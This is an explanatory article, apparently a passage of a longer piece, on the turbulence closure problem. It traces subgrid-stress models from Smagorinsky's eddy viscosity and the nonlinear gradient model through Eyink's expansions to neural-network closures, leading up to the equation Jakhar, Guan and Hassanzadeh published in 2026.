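# The University of Chicago turbulence equation found with AI and physics

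## The problem of eddies too small to compute

On 10 February 2026, Karan Jakhar, Yifei Guan and Pedram Hassanzadeh published an equation for turbulence in the journal *Physical Review Letters*. It gives the effect of small eddies on large ones in a two-dimensional fluid, using only the large eddies as input. An algorithm that searches data for short formulas found the equation in the output of simulations, and the three researchers then derived it by hand. Hassanzadeh works on geophysics and applied mathematics at the University of Chicago. Jakhar had worked with him as a visiting doctoral student and Guan as a postdoctoral researcher, according to the University of Chicago's *Scientists pair AI and human knowledge to tackle notoriously difficult physics question*. *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, a preprint by the same three researchers,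 had described the equation in September 2025.

### Why nobody computes every eddy

Turbulence is the irregular, swirling motion of a fluid in which inertia far outweighs viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. Ocean currents and the smoke above a forest fire are turbulent. The swirls, or eddies, come in many sizes. In the atmosphere the largest are thousands of kilometres across, while viscosity smooths the air only at sizes of roughly 0.1 to 10 millimetres. *Exactly Divergence-free Hybrid Discontinuous Galerkin Method for Incompressible Turbulent Flows* (2020) gives the range as more than nine orders of magnitude. Eddies of different sizes exchange energy and momentum, so a forecast of the large ones goes wrong if it ignores the small ones.

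The Navier–Stokes equations describe all of this motion. They apply Newton's second law to each small parcel of fluid. For a fluid of constant density, in dimensionless units, they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re) ∇²u + F,  with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity and p is the pressure. The first term is how fast the velocity changes at a fixed point. The second describes how the flow carries its own velocity from place to place. It multiplies u by itself, and that product makes the whole subject difficult. The terms on the right are the push from high pressure to low, the smoothing effect of viscosity, and F, which collects outside influences such as stirring, drag and the Coriolis force of a rotating planet. The condition ∇·u = 0 keeps fluid from piling up anywhere. Re is the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertia to viscosity. The higher it is, the wider the range of eddy sizes.

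A direct numerical simulation, or DNS, solves these equations on a grid fine enough to capture every eddy. In *Anomalous Scaling of Structure Functions and Dynamic Constraints on Turbulence Simulations*, Yakhot and Sreenivasan worked through the standard estimate of how much computation this takes, which is based on Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence. If the largest eddies have size L, the smallest have a size of about L/Re^(3/4), where Re is the Reynolds number. A grid that covers both needs Re^(3/4) points in each direction, or Re^(9/4) points in a three-dimensional box. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, which brings the total work to about Re³, so doubling the Reynolds number multiplies the work by eight. Yakhot and Sreenivasan argued that the work grows faster, as Re⁴, because the most violent fluctuations occur at sizes smaller than L/Re^(3/4).

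The largest three-dimensional DNS so far simulated turbulence with 32,768 points in each direction. Researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology ran it on the Frontier supercomputer, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *the new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations 35 trillion grid points* (2026). If its points were a millimetre apart, the grid would fill a cube about 33 metres on a side. The state of the art in global models, described in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025), has a resolution of a kilometre, which is a million times coarser than a millimetre. *Towards Specialized Supercomputers for Climate Sciences* (2024) estimates that each doubling of a climate model's horizontal resolution takes 8 to 16 times more computing. Going from a kilometre to a millimetre takes twenty doublings, which even at the lower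 rate would require about a billion billion times more computing.

### What filtering leaves behind

Practical models compute the large eddies and estimate the effect of the smaller ones. The usual method in turbulence research is large-eddy simulation (LES), which runs on a coarse grid. It needs equations for the large eddies alone, which researchers derive by filtering the Navier–Stokes equations.

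A filter is a moving average. At each point it replaces the velocity by a weighted mean of the velocities nearby:

ū(x) = ∫ G(r) u(x − r) dr.

The weights G add up to one and fade over a distance Δ, the filter width. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh used a Gaussian bell curve for G and set Δ to twice the spacing of the LES grid. The smoothed velocity ū is the resolved flow. The subgrid part u′ is what the averaging removes, so u = ū + u′.

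The next step is to filter every term of the equation. Most terms are simple to filter because the average of a sum or derivative is the sum or derivative of the averages. The filtered pressure term, for instance, is −∇p̄. But the filtered product of two velocities generally differs from the product of the filtered velocities. Suppose one patch of water moves east at speed 1 and north at speed 1, while a neighbouring patch inside the same filter width moves west at 1 and south at 1. Both filtered velocities are zero, so the water appears to be at rest on the coarse grid. But the product of the eastward and northward velocities is +1 in both patches, so the filtered product is 1. The northward-moving water carries eastward momentum and the southward-moving water carries westward momentum, so together they transport momentum in a way that the filtered velocities do not capture.

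The difference between the filtered product and the product of the filtered velocities is the subgrid stress:

τ_ij = ⟨u_i u_j⟩ − ū_i ū_j.

The angle brackets stand for the same filter as the bar, and i and j label the directions. With this definition the filtered equation becomes

∂ū/∂t + (ū·∇)ū = −∇p̄ + (1/Re) ∇²ū − ∇·τ + F̄.

The filtered equation matches the original except for a new term, −∇·τ, through which the unresolved eddies affect the resolved flow. In two dimensions τ has three independent components, τ_11, τ_22 and τ_12, since τ_21 equals τ_12. Multiplying ū + u′ by itself splits τ into three parts: the Leonard stress, from large eddies interacting with each other; the cross stress, from large eddies interacting with small ones; and the Reynolds stress, from small eddies interacting with each other. An LES does not compute u′, so it cannot calculate the cross and Reynolds stresses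 from their definitions.

A closure, which climate modellers usually call a parameterization, is a formula or trained model that supplies τ from the resolved flow alone. Jakhar and colleagues note in the preprint that a century of research has produced no general way to derive closures from first principles. They describe defects in existing closures as the main source of the uncertainty in weather forecasts and climate projections that comes from missing knowledge.

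Researchers need the true stress to learn or judge a closure, and they can calculate it from a DNS of a small enough flow. Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023) described the procedure in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, an earlier paper from the same group. They smoothed the DNS fields, then transferred them to an LES grid 4 to 64 times coarser in each direction, which in two dimensions has between 16 and about 4,000 times fewer points. The result is called filtered DNS. Smoothing alone loses little information, since a Gaussian filter weakens small eddies without erasing them and a suitable calculation can restore them. The information is lost in the transfer to the coarse grid. Jakhar, Guan and colleagues also warned that the "true" stress is not unique, because it changes with the choice of filter.

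The closure problem is separate from the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which asked whether smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. The answer is no. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that the speed of a smoothly forced flow can grow without bound in a finite time. In November, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had proved the same without forcing. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the evaluation for the prize as "deliberately unhurried". None of this work supplies a formula for τ, and mathematicians have long known that solutions stay smooth in two dimensions.

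### Energy and enstrophy in two dimensions

Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh worked with a fluid that moves only in a plane. In three dimensions, a flow can stretch a vortex and make it spin faster, as skaters spin faster by drawing in their arms. A flow in a plane has no third direction in which to stretch a vortex, so without viscosity or forcing each parcel of fluid keeps its vorticity ω, or local spin. The flow then conserves both its kinetic energy, ½|u|² summed over the domain, where u is the velocity, and its enstrophy, ½ω² summed the same way.

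These two constraints determine where the energy goes. Halving the size of an eddy while keeping its energy the same quadruples its enstrophy. Suppose that eddies of one size lose one unit of energy, some of it to eddies twice as large and the rest to eddies half as large. Each unit of energy carries a quarter as much enstrophy in the larger eddies as it did originally, and four times as much in the smaller ones. Energy and enstrophy are both conserved only if four fifths of the energy goes to the larger eddies, which puts four fifths of the enstrophy in the smaller ones.

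This reasoning goes back to Ragnar Fjørtoft, who showed that a two-dimensional flow cannot exchange energy between just two sizes of motion. According to *Robert H. Kraichnan* (2010), T. D. Lee showed that a steady cascade of energy from large eddies to small ones, which is normal in three dimensions, would violate the conservation of enstrophy in two. In 1967 the physicist Robert Kraichnan used these restrictions to work out where the energy and enstrophy go. If something stirs a two-dimensional fluid at one size, energy moves on average towards larger eddies and enstrophy towards smaller ones. *Nonlinear superposition of direct and inverse cascades in two-dimensional turbulence* (2011) gives his predictions for the energy spectrum, which is the amount of energy at each wavenumber k (a higher k means smaller eddies). The spectrum falls as k^(−5/3) at sizes larger than the stirring and more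 steeply, as k^(−3), at smaller sizes. The energy keeps moving to larger sizes until friction removes it, which is one reason simulations of this kind include a drag term.

Cascades describe averages over the whole flow. At any single point and moment, energy may cross the filter width in either direction. The rate at which it leaves the resolved flow is

P = −τ_ij S_ij,

summed over i and j, where S_ij = ½(∂ū_i/∂x_j + ∂ū_j/∂x_i) is the strain rate, a measure of how fast the resolved flow deforms the fluid. Where P is positive, the unresolved eddies drain the large ones, much as friction would. Where P is negative, they feed them, and this return of energy is backscatter. A closure that can only act as friction has no way to represent it. Jakhar and colleagues pointed out in the earlier paper that operational climate models at the time left backscatter out of their treatment of ocean eddies,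 although it matters there, because most practical closures give it up for the sake of stability.

Two-dimensional flow can represent weather and ocean eddies because those motions are much wider than they are deep, and because the planet rotates. Strong rotation makes a three-dimensional flow behave more like a two-dimensional one, and *Inverse cascades in turbulence and the case of rotating flows* (2012) cites simulations in which rotating three-dimensional flows moved energy to large scales. The four test flows in the 2025 preprint differ in the size of the stirring and in the strength of a Coriolis effect that varies with latitude. Between them they produce both the jets and the round vortices seen in the atmosphere and ocean. Two-dimensional flows also take less computation to simulate. In the group's earlier paper, a DNS grid of 1,024 or 2,048 points a side was enough, a few million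 points at most, so a fully resolved solution was available for comparison.

The idealisation also leaves out vertical motion, layers of different density, clouds and coastlines. It excludes the stretching of vortices, which dominates small-scale turbulence in the real atmosphere. Even at sizes where two-dimensional theory might seem to apply, the observations are mixed. *Nonlinear superposition of direct and inverse cascades in two-dimensional turbulence* mentions measurements at 10 to 100 kilometres in which energy appears to move towards smaller scales, and suggests that large coherent motions may mask a transfer in the other direction. A closure that works in two dimensions has therefore passed a first test, but will face further difficulties in a model of the actual ocean.

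### What a closure has to do

In the preprint, Jakhar and colleagues say an ideal closure should do three things. It should reproduce the structure of the subgrid stress, with the right values in the right places. It should also reproduce the transfers of energy and enstrophy between resolved and unresolved eddies, including backscatter. And when it supplies τ inside a running LES, the simulation should remain stable and keep the main characteristics of the DNS, such as its energy and enstrophy spectra. For weather and climate, they are also interested in rare extremes, which they represent with the tails of the vorticity distribution, the few places where the fluid spins unusually fast.

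Researchers check the first two demands offline, or *a priori*. They take a stored snapshot of filtered DNS, compute τ from the closure using only the resolved velocities, and compare the result with the true τ. The usual score is the pattern correlation, which equals 1 when the two fields rise and fall together across the domain and 0 when they are unrelated. This score ignores overall magnitude, so a closure that returned exactly half the true stress everywhere would still score 1. A high score for τ also does not guarantee a high score for P, because the energy transfer depends on how the stress lines up with the strain. Researchers therefore need to compare P separately, in both size and pattern.

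The third demand requires an online, or *a posteriori*, test, in which the closure runs inside the LES and supplies the stress at every time step. Each small error alters the flow from which the closure computes the next stress, so errors that look harmless in a snapshot can grow until the simulation breaks down. Turbulence is chaotic, so the individual eddies in even a very good LES soon diverge from those in the DNS. Researchers can therefore compare the two directly only over a short forecast, and they compare statistics for longer runs.

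A closure that does well in one kind of test often does poorly in the other. Before 2025, the standard closures came in two families. Gradient closures, built from the local slopes of the resolved velocity, closely match the true stress offline but then make the simulation unstable. Eddy-viscosity closures, which treat the small eddies as extra friction, run stably online but give a stress that looks little like the true one.

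## 1963 to 2006: closures derived by hand

Researchers who design functional closures, such as eddy viscosities, try to reproduce the effect of the small eddies on the energy of the large ones, and accept a stress with the wrong pattern. Those who design structural closures, such as gradient closures, try to reproduce the stress itself, often by expanding it in a series, and hope that the right energy transfer follows. Both kinds were developed by hand, decades before anyone searched turbulence data with an algorithm. By 2006, researchers in the structural tradition had derived the terms of the equation that the Chicago group published in 2026.

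### Small eddies as friction

Viscosity arises because molecules wander between neighbouring layers of a fluid and carry momentum with them, which evens out differences in speed. Small eddies also carry momentum between layers, over longer distances. In 1963 the American meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky used this likeness in a model of the atmosphere, treating the unresolved eddies as extra viscosity:

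τ_ij = −2 ν_e S_ij,  with ν_e = (C_S Δ)² |S| and |S| = √(2 S_ij S_ij).

Here ν_e is the eddy viscosity, Δ is the filter width and S_ij is the strain rate of the resolved flow. C_S is a dimensionless number the user chooses, typically between 0.1 and 0.2. Unlike the viscosity of water, ν_e is larger where the flow deforms faster. In two dimensions, the formula covers only the stress left after subtracting the average of τ_11 and τ_22 from each. That average pushes equally in all directions, as pressure does, so the simulation can absorb it into the pressure.

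Cecil Leith adapted the idea to two-dimensional turbulence, where enstrophy rather than energy moves towards small sizes. His eddy viscosity depends on how sharply the vorticity changes from place to place:

ν_e = (C_L Δ)³ |∇ω̄|.

The cube keeps the units right, because a vorticity gradient has one more length in its denominator than a strain rate. Small-scale variations in the flow add more to the vorticity gradient than to the strain, so Leith's friction is strongest where the flow has a lot of fine structure.

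Putting either formula into the energy transfer P = −τ_ij S_ij gives

P = 2 ν_e S_ij S_ij = ν_e |S|².

Neither factor can be negative, so energy can only leave the resolved flow. This makes the simulations stable, because the friction damps any ripple that a numerical error introduces. It also rules out backscatter. In two dimensions, the constant drain is wrong even on average, because energy has no net movement towards small scales.

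Measured results match this. In their 2023 paper, Jakhar and colleagues cite studies in which the pattern correlation between eddy-viscosity stresses and the true stress stays below 0.5, and others in which the closures remove too much energy. In the 2025 preprint, Jakhar and colleagues add that the excess friction also worsens the representation of extreme events. One cause of the low correlation is that the formula makes the stress proportional to the strain rate. The directions in which the small eddies push and pull hardest must therefore match the directions in which the large flow stretches and squeezes, but the true stress need not align this way.

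The best value of C_S differs from flow to flow. In the early 1990s Massimo Germano, Douglas Lilly and others developed dynamic versions of the closure, which calculate the constant from the resolved flow while the simulation runs. The method applies a second, wider filter, called the test filter, to the resolved velocity. If [ ]_t stands for the test filter, the quantity

L_ij = [ū_i ū_j]_t − [ū_i]_t [ū_j]_t

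contains only resolved velocities, so the simulation can compute it exactly. It also equals the difference between the subgrid stress at the wider filter width and the test-filtered subgrid stress at the original one. Writing Smagorinsky's formula for both stresses, with the same constant, turns this identity into L_ij = C_S² M_ij, where M_ij is another combination of resolved quantities. The equations for the separate components generally disagree about C_S², so Lilly took the least-squares compromise, C_S² = L_ij M_ij / (M_kl M_kl).

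This ratio can be negative, which makes the eddy viscosity negative too. Since P = ν_e |S|², energy then flows back to the resolved eddies, as it does in real turbulence. But viscosity ν damps a ripple of wavenumber k at the rate νk², so a negative viscosity amplifies ripples, and the smallest ones on the grid grow fastest. If the viscosity stays negative for long in one place, those ripples overwhelm the simulation. Many users therefore clip the result, replacing negative values of ν_e with zero, or average the ratio over the whole domain to keep it positive. Clipping removes all the backscatter that the dynamic method had detected.

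### Expanding the filter

Anthony Leonard took the structural approach in the mid-1970s, and Clark, Ferziger and Reynolds developed it in 1979. They started from the fact that a smooth velocity varies almost linearly over the short distance that a filter averages. The derivation is easiest in one dimension, with a single velocity u(x) and the stress τ = ⟨u²⟩ − ū².

The filter's weights G(r) add up to one. They are also symmetric, so the average of r is zero. The average of r² is Δ²/12, the same as for a plain average over an interval of length Δ. Researchers conventionally choose the width of the Gaussian filter to match this value.

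The Taylor series of any smooth function a near x is

a(x − r) = a − r a′ + ½ r² a″ − …

where a prime stands for a derivative at x. Averaging each term with the weights G removes the term in r and replaces r² by Δ²/12:

ā = a + (Δ²/24) a″ + terms in Δ⁴ and higher.

Applying this to a = u and squaring the result gives

ū² = u² + (Δ²/12) u u″ + …

Applying it to a = u², whose second derivative is 2(u′)² + 2u u″, gives

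⟨u²⟩ = u² + (Δ²/12) [(u′)² + u u″] + …

The terms u² and (Δ²/12) u u″ appear in both lines and cancel in the difference, which leaves

τ = (Δ²/12) (u′)² + …

This still contains the unfiltered velocity, which a large-eddy simulation does not have. But u and ū differ only by terms in Δ², so replacing u′ by ū′ changes τ only by terms in Δ⁴, which the formula has already dropped. In two or three dimensions the same steps, applied to the product of two velocity components, give

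τ_ij = (Δ²/12) (∂ū_i/∂x_k) (∂ū_j/∂x_k),

summed over k. This is the nonlinear gradient model, or NGM2, after the power of Δ. Other papers call it the Clark model, the tensor-diffusivity model or simply the nonlinear model.

The only coefficient, 1/12, comes from the shape of the filter. It needs no tuning and does not depend on the Reynolds number, the stirring or the kind of fluid. Jakhar and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that the derivation applies beyond turbulence, to the filtered product of any two smooth quantities. With a velocity and a temperature, it gives the heat that small eddies carry. The derivation requires r² to have a finite average. This rules out the sharp spectral filter, which deletes every wave shorter than some limit and leaves longer ones unchanged.

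A single sine wave, u = sin kx, gives an idea of NGM2's accuracy, because its true stress under a Gaussian filter can be calculated exactly. The average stress from NGM2 is 90 per cent of the true average when the wave is four filter widths long, and 64 per cent when it is two. In both cases the peaks and troughs of the stress are in the right places. Turbulence contains many waves at once, but most of the velocity is in the long ones, and the pattern correlation of NGM2 with the true stress exceeds 0.9 in both two and three dimensions.

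### Simulations that blew up

Despite this agreement, simulations using NGM2 broke down. Jakhar and colleagues list studies from 1994 to 2006, mostly of three-dimensional turbulence, that reported the problem. Those studies attributed it to too little dissipation, too much backscatter or both, but Jakhar and colleagues write that the exact reasons remained unclear.

The formula itself suggests why backscatter came under suspicion. The stress acts on the flow through the force −∂τ_ij/∂x_j. For NGM2, with ∇·ū = 0, this force simplifies to

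−(Δ²/12) S_jk ∂²ū_i/∂x_j∂x_k.

Ordinary viscosity contributes ν ∂²ū_i/∂x_k∂x_k, so NGM2 behaves like a viscosity whose value depends on direction, which explains the name "tensor-diffusivity". This effective viscosity is positive along directions in which the flow squeezes the fluid, where the strain rate is negative, and negative along directions in which the flow stretches it. A fluid of constant density that contracts in one direction must expand in another, so wherever the flow deforms the fluid, NGM2 amplifies ripples along at least one direction.

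This behavior is partly realistic. *Explicit-filtering large-eddy simulation using the tensor-diffusivity model* (2001) lists backscatter along the stretching directions and net dissipation over the whole flow as properties of both the exact stress and NGM2. The danger comes from using only an approximation of that balance on a coarse grid, where energy cannot pass to still smaller eddies as it normally would.

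Some researchers clipped the closure, discarding the stress wherever it would return energy to the resolved flow. This stabilised the simulation, but the clipped closure, like an eddy viscosity, could not represent this transfer. Others adjusted the size of the stress with the dynamic method, or kept the pattern from NGM2 and estimated the magnitude of the stress separately. The most common remedy was the mixed model, which added an eddy viscosity to NGM2.

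Carati, Winckelmans and Jeanmart (2001), in *On the modelling of the subgrid-scale and filtered-scale stress tensors*, gave a reason for using a mixed model. They split the unknown stress into one part due mainly to the smooth filter and another due mainly to the coarse grid. A series in the resolved velocity can recover the filter's part. The grid's part involves information lost in the move to the coarse grid, so they found no exact result for it and offered theoretical arguments for an eddy viscosity. *Explicit-filtering large-eddy simulation using the tensor-diffusivity model* combined the two approaches by adding a dynamic Smagorinsky term to NGM2. Winckelmans, Wray and colleagues (2001) pursued the same combination in *Tensor-diffusivity mixed model*.

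Researchers later used versions of these repaired closures to simulate the ocean and the lowest layer of the atmosphere. But in strictly two-dimensional flow, the repairs have a problem that does not arise in three dimensions.

### No energy transfer in two dimensions

In two dimensions NGM2 transfers no energy between resolved and unresolved eddies, in either direction, at any point. The proof takes a few lines. At a given point, write the slopes of the resolved velocity as a matrix A, whose entry in row i and column k is ∂ū_i/∂x_k. Since ∇·ū = 0, the two diagonal entries must cancel:

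A = [[a, b], [c, −a]].

The NGM2 stress is (Δ²/12) A Aᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged, and the strain rate S is the average of A and Aᵀ:

A Aᵀ = [[a² + b², a(c − b)], [a(c − b), a² + c²]],

S = [[a, (b + c)/2], [(b + c)/2, −a]].

The energy transfer P is then −Δ²/12 times the sum of the products of matching entries. That sum, which is also the trace of A AᵀS, is

a(a² + b²) + a(c − b)(c + b) − a(a² + c²) = ab² + a(c² − b²) − ac² = 0.

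For example, take a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0. Then A Aᵀ = [[5, −2], [−2, 1]] and S = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. The diagonal entries contribute 5 and −1, and the two off-diagonal entries contribute −2 each. The total is 5 − 1 − 4 = 0, so the stress does no work on the flow even though it is far from zero.

Gregory Eyink, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, explained the geometry behind this cancellation. In 2006 Eyink, in *A Turbulent Constitutive Law for the Two-Dimensional Inverse Energy Cascade*, wrote the two-dimensional energy transfer as

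P = −σ δτ cos 2θ.

Here σ is the rate at which the resolved flow stretches the fluid, δτ is the difference between the largest and smallest pull of the stress, and θ is the angle between the directions of greatest stretching and greatest pull. An eddy viscosity fixes θ at 90 degrees, where the small eddies resist the stretching most and so drain the most energy from the large ones. A negative eddy viscosity, which Kraichnan and others had used to describe the inverse cascade, fixes it at 0 degrees, where backscatter is greatest. NGM2 always gives 45 degrees, where cos 2θ is zero. In real turbulence θ varies from point to point and determines where energy moves up or down in scale, but each of these closures holds it at a single value.

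In three dimensions NGM2 does transfer energy. Eyink's expression for that transfer has one part from the stretching of vortices and another from the cubes of the three principal strain rates. Both parts are zero in two dimensions, because a flow in a plane cannot stretch its vortices and its two principal strain rates are equal and opposite, so their cubes cancel. Kraichnan had found support for this in 1971, when he showed that three interacting waves in two dimensions exchange no energy if two of them have the same wavelength. With an approximate theory he estimated that about 90 per cent of the energy flux comes from trios in which the longest wave is at least twice as long as the middle one, and about 60 per cent from trios in which it is at least eight times as long. Kraichnan's argument concerned averages over the whole flow, and Eyink's proof extended the conclusion to each point.

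The cancellation also limits the standard repairs. Clipping NGM2 wherever it returns energy to the resolved flow has no effect in two dimensions, because NGM2 never returns any. In a mixed model, the eddy viscosity has to supply the whole energy transfer, and a positive eddy viscosity can only remove energy from the resolved flow. A two-dimensional simulation could therefore have the NGM2 stress pattern and still have no backscatter.

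Jakhar and colleagues cite papers from 2003 and 2006 by Shiyi Chen and co-workers, including Eyink, for the finding that NGM2 reproduces the transfer of enstrophy well but not that of energy. Anyone who tested the closure in two dimensions against the stress pattern and the enstrophy transfer would have found good agreement on both.

### Beyond the Δ² term

Several researchers had continued the Taylor series beyond Δ² long before 2025. According to Eyink's *Multi-Scale Gradient Expansion of the Turbulent Stress Tensor*, Yeo and Bedford (1988), Leonard (1997) and Carati, Winckelmans and Jeanmart (2001) developed a series that gives the stress from the resolved velocity alone. In their title, Yeo and Bedford described their aim as "closure-free turbulence modeling". Carati and his co-authors also treated the problem for many kinds of filter in *Exact Expansions for Filtered-Scales Modelling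 with a Wide Class of LES Filters* (1999).

All three approaches undo the filter, calculate the product of the unfiltered velocities and filter the result. Carati and his co-authors found a compact way to get every coefficient at once. It works by following what a filter does to an exponential function. A Gaussian filter multiplies e^(φx) by exp(φ²Δ²/24). If one resolved velocity is e^(φx) and the other is e^(ψx), undoing the filter divides each by its own factor, and filtering their product multiplies it by exp((φ + ψ)²Δ²/24). The overall factor is

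exp(φψΔ²/12) = 1 + (Δ²/12) φψ + (Δ⁴/288) φ²ψ² + …

Subtracting the product of the resolved velocities removes the 1. Each remaining power of φ or ψ stands for one derivative of the corresponding velocity. The Δ² term is NGM2, and the Chicago equation adds the Δ⁴ term, a product of second derivatives. That term's coefficient therefore follows from a formula published in 2001, which affects how much of the 2026 result was new.

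Carati and colleagues also concluded from this work that such a series is reversible in time, which helps explain why it is hard to use on its own. Every term is a product of two velocity derivatives, so reversing the whole flow leaves the filter's part of the stress unchanged but changes the sign of the strain rate, and with it the energy transfer. Without viscosity, and neglecting the effects of the grid, a flow governed by this stress can therefore run backwards and return to its starting point. An eddy viscosity, by contrast, drains energy whichever way the flow runs. The series has no such built-in friction at any order, so a simulation that needs some has to get it from elsewhere or from the way the flow organises itself. Carati and colleagues illustrated the reversibility with numerical results. They also noted that the dynamic method, surprisingly, is reversible too, because its constant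 changes sign when the flow is reversed, unless it is clipped.

Eyink was sceptical of the whole approach. Undoing a Gaussian filter means multiplying each wave by the inverse of the factor that weakened it. This inverse is about 5 for a wave as long as the filter width, but about 270 billion for a wave a quarter as long, so tiny errors at small scales would swamp everything else. Many smooth velocity fields with finite energy could not have come from a Gaussian filter. The series does not converge for these fields, and a simulation with a truncated series is not guaranteed to avoid them. Eyink warned that the simulation's solution could blow up in a finite time, and that a series that is exact with infinitely many terms may behave badly with only a few. He also pointed out that the exact effect of the eliminated eddies depends on distant points and on the history of the flow, and has a random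 component, so a local formula can only approximate it.

The objection is weaker on a coarse grid. If the grid spacing is half the filter width, as in the Chicago papers, the shortest wave the grid can represent along either axis is one filter width long, and the large factors never arise. A truncated series also avoids applying the full inverse. Whether the truncated series remains stable therefore has to be tested in simulations and could not be determined in advance from Eyink's argument.

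Eyink's own alternative was a double series, arranged by the order of the derivatives and by the size of the eddies. He first divided the velocity into layers, each containing eddies about half the size of those in the layer before, and then expanded each layer in derivatives. This series provably converges to the true stress under realistic conditions. But it is not a closure, because it contains the velocities of eddies smaller than the filter width. Eyink left the problem of estimating those velocities to future work.

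Keeping only the resolved layer, however, closes the series again. Eyink wrote out its terms up to second derivatives for any symmetric filter in any number of dimensions. The three terms are a product of first derivatives, a product of second derivatives, and a product of Laplacians, which are sums of second derivatives. For a Gaussian filter of the usual width, the first two coefficients become Δ²/12 and Δ⁴/288 and the third becomes zero, which gives exactly the Chicago equation.

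In the two-dimensional paper, Eyink examined how the second-derivative terms affect the energy. He used a variant of the expansion that counts only the longer separations in the resolved layer, which changes the coefficients so that the product of Laplacians remains. He found two contributions that the Δ² term lacks. One acts as an eddy viscosity whose size and sign depend on how the stretching direction turns towards higher vorticity. If it turns clockwise, the viscosity is negative and energy returns to the large eddies. The other is a pull along the vorticity contours. Eyink proved that the averages of the two effects are proportional, and that for a Gaussian filter the turning of the stretching direction accounts for about 93 per cent of their combined mean. On average, both effects send energy to larger scales as long as the flow lengthens the vorticity contours, which turbulence tends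 to do.

Eyink also identified a way for backscatter to occur through eddies smaller than the filter width. Suppose a large eddy stretches a small round vortex into a long, thin ellipse. The vortex keeps the same area and the same circulation, which is the fluid's speed around the edge multiplied by the edge's length. The edge gets longer, so the speed around it falls, and the small vortex loses energy to the large eddy. In 2006, Chen, Eyink and their co-workers tested this account against simulations of the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations and laboratory experiments, and the data supported it as the main cause of the inverse cascade. The result is less encouraging for a closed formula, because the main contribution comes from eddies that a large-eddy simulation does not compute.

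The simulations in that comparison resolved the flow in order to analyse it, and did not test a closure by running it in a coarse model. Neither of Eyink's two papers includes a large-eddy simulation, and the mixed-model work of 2001 used only the Δ² term, with Smagorinsky's friction added. Eyink suggested that if his formulas survived comparison with data, they might be "a good point of departure" for a practical scheme to model the two-dimensional inverse cascade. In the preprint, Jakhar and colleagues write that gradient closures received so little attention afterwards because researchers did not know what was wrong with NGM2 and generally preferred eddy viscosities, which were stable.

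## 2018 to 2023: neural networks and the first equations learned from data

While gradient closures were neglected, researchers began training neural networks to estimate the effect of the small eddies, without choosing a formula in advance. A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, using weights set by training, and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. In these studies, that function usually replaces negative values with zero.

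The training data are pairs taken from filtered DNS. One half of each pair is the resolved flow, and the other is the true subgrid term. Studies of two-dimensional flow often use the vorticity equation, so their networks return not the stress τ itself but Π, the rate at which the stress changes the vorticity at each point. Π follows from τ by differentiating twice. The usual inputs are the resolved vorticity and the streamfunction, a single field whose slopes give both components of the velocity. Researchers feed in the resolved flow, measure the mean squared error

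L = (1/n) Σ |Π_network − Π_true|²

over n samples, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. After many repetitions they test the network on snapshots that it was not trained on.

### Two networks for two-dimensional turbulence

In *Sub-grid modelling for two-dimensional turbulence using neural networks* (2018), Maulik, San and colleagues used a small network, with two layers of 50 units each, to calculate Π at one grid point at a time. Its 20 inputs were the vorticity and streamfunction at that point and its eight neighbours, plus the two quantities that set the eddy viscosity in Smagorinsky's and Leith's formulas. They trained and validated the network on only five of 40,000 available snapshots, all from unforced turbulence at a Reynolds number of 32,000.

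Simulations with this closure ran stably and gave a realistic energy spectrum, even at a Reynolds number of 64,000. But Maulik and colleagues had set the output to zero wherever it would sharpen the vorticity pattern instead of smoothing it, which removed roughly half of the predicted values. They also found that offline error poorly predicted online quality. A two-layer network had the lowest error in their search, but a five-layer network produced a better spectrum. Leaving out the two eddy-viscosity inputs barely changed the training error, but the simulation then formed large structures that do not exist in the real flow.

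Guan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Stable a posteriori LES of 2D turbulence using convolutional neural networks*, wanted a network that could keep its backscatter. Guan and Hassanzadeh, who both worked on this paper, later developed the 2026 equation with a third researcher. The team used a convolutional network, a type developed for images, which applies the same small grid of weights across the whole domain. It had ten layers, each combining values from blocks of 5 × 5 points, so an output could depend on the flow up to 20 grid points away. It had 927,041 adjustable numbers, compared with 3,651 in the network of Maulik and colleagues.

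In unforced turbulence at a Reynolds number of 32,000, the predicted Π had a correlation of 0.93 with the true one. The small network reached 0.86, and a dynamic Smagorinsky closure with its negative viscosities clipped reached 0.55. Online, the small network blew up unless Guan and colleagues removed its backscatter, and it then drained energy too fast. The convolutional network needed no such repair if it had enough training data:

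| Training snapshots | Correlation with true Π | Correlation at backscatter points | Simulations from five starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.78 | 0.63 | blew up |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.76 | blew up |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | noisy and unrealistic in some cases |
| 30,000 | 0.92 | 0.91 | stable and accurate |
| 50,000 | 0.93 | 0.92 | stable and accurate |

Backscatter points here are those where the subgrid term sharpens the vorticity pattern, which is a different test from a negative energy transfer P. When trained on few snapshots, the network predicted these points much worse than the rest. Guan and colleagues suspected, but did not prove, that this made the simulations unstable. They also warned that the threshold between 0.90 and 0.92 might apply only to this flow. With 50,000 snapshots, the simulation reproduced both the energy spectrum and the rare, extreme values of vorticity.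 When they removed the backscatter from this network, the simulation became about as over-damped as one with dynamic Smagorinsky.

### Data, opacity and extrapolation

By the early 2020s, a network could run stably and accurately in two-dimensional turbulence. In the 2025 preprint, Jakhar and colleagues argue that this had not solved the problem because networks need a lot of DNS data, are hard to interpret, and fail on flows unlike those in their training data.

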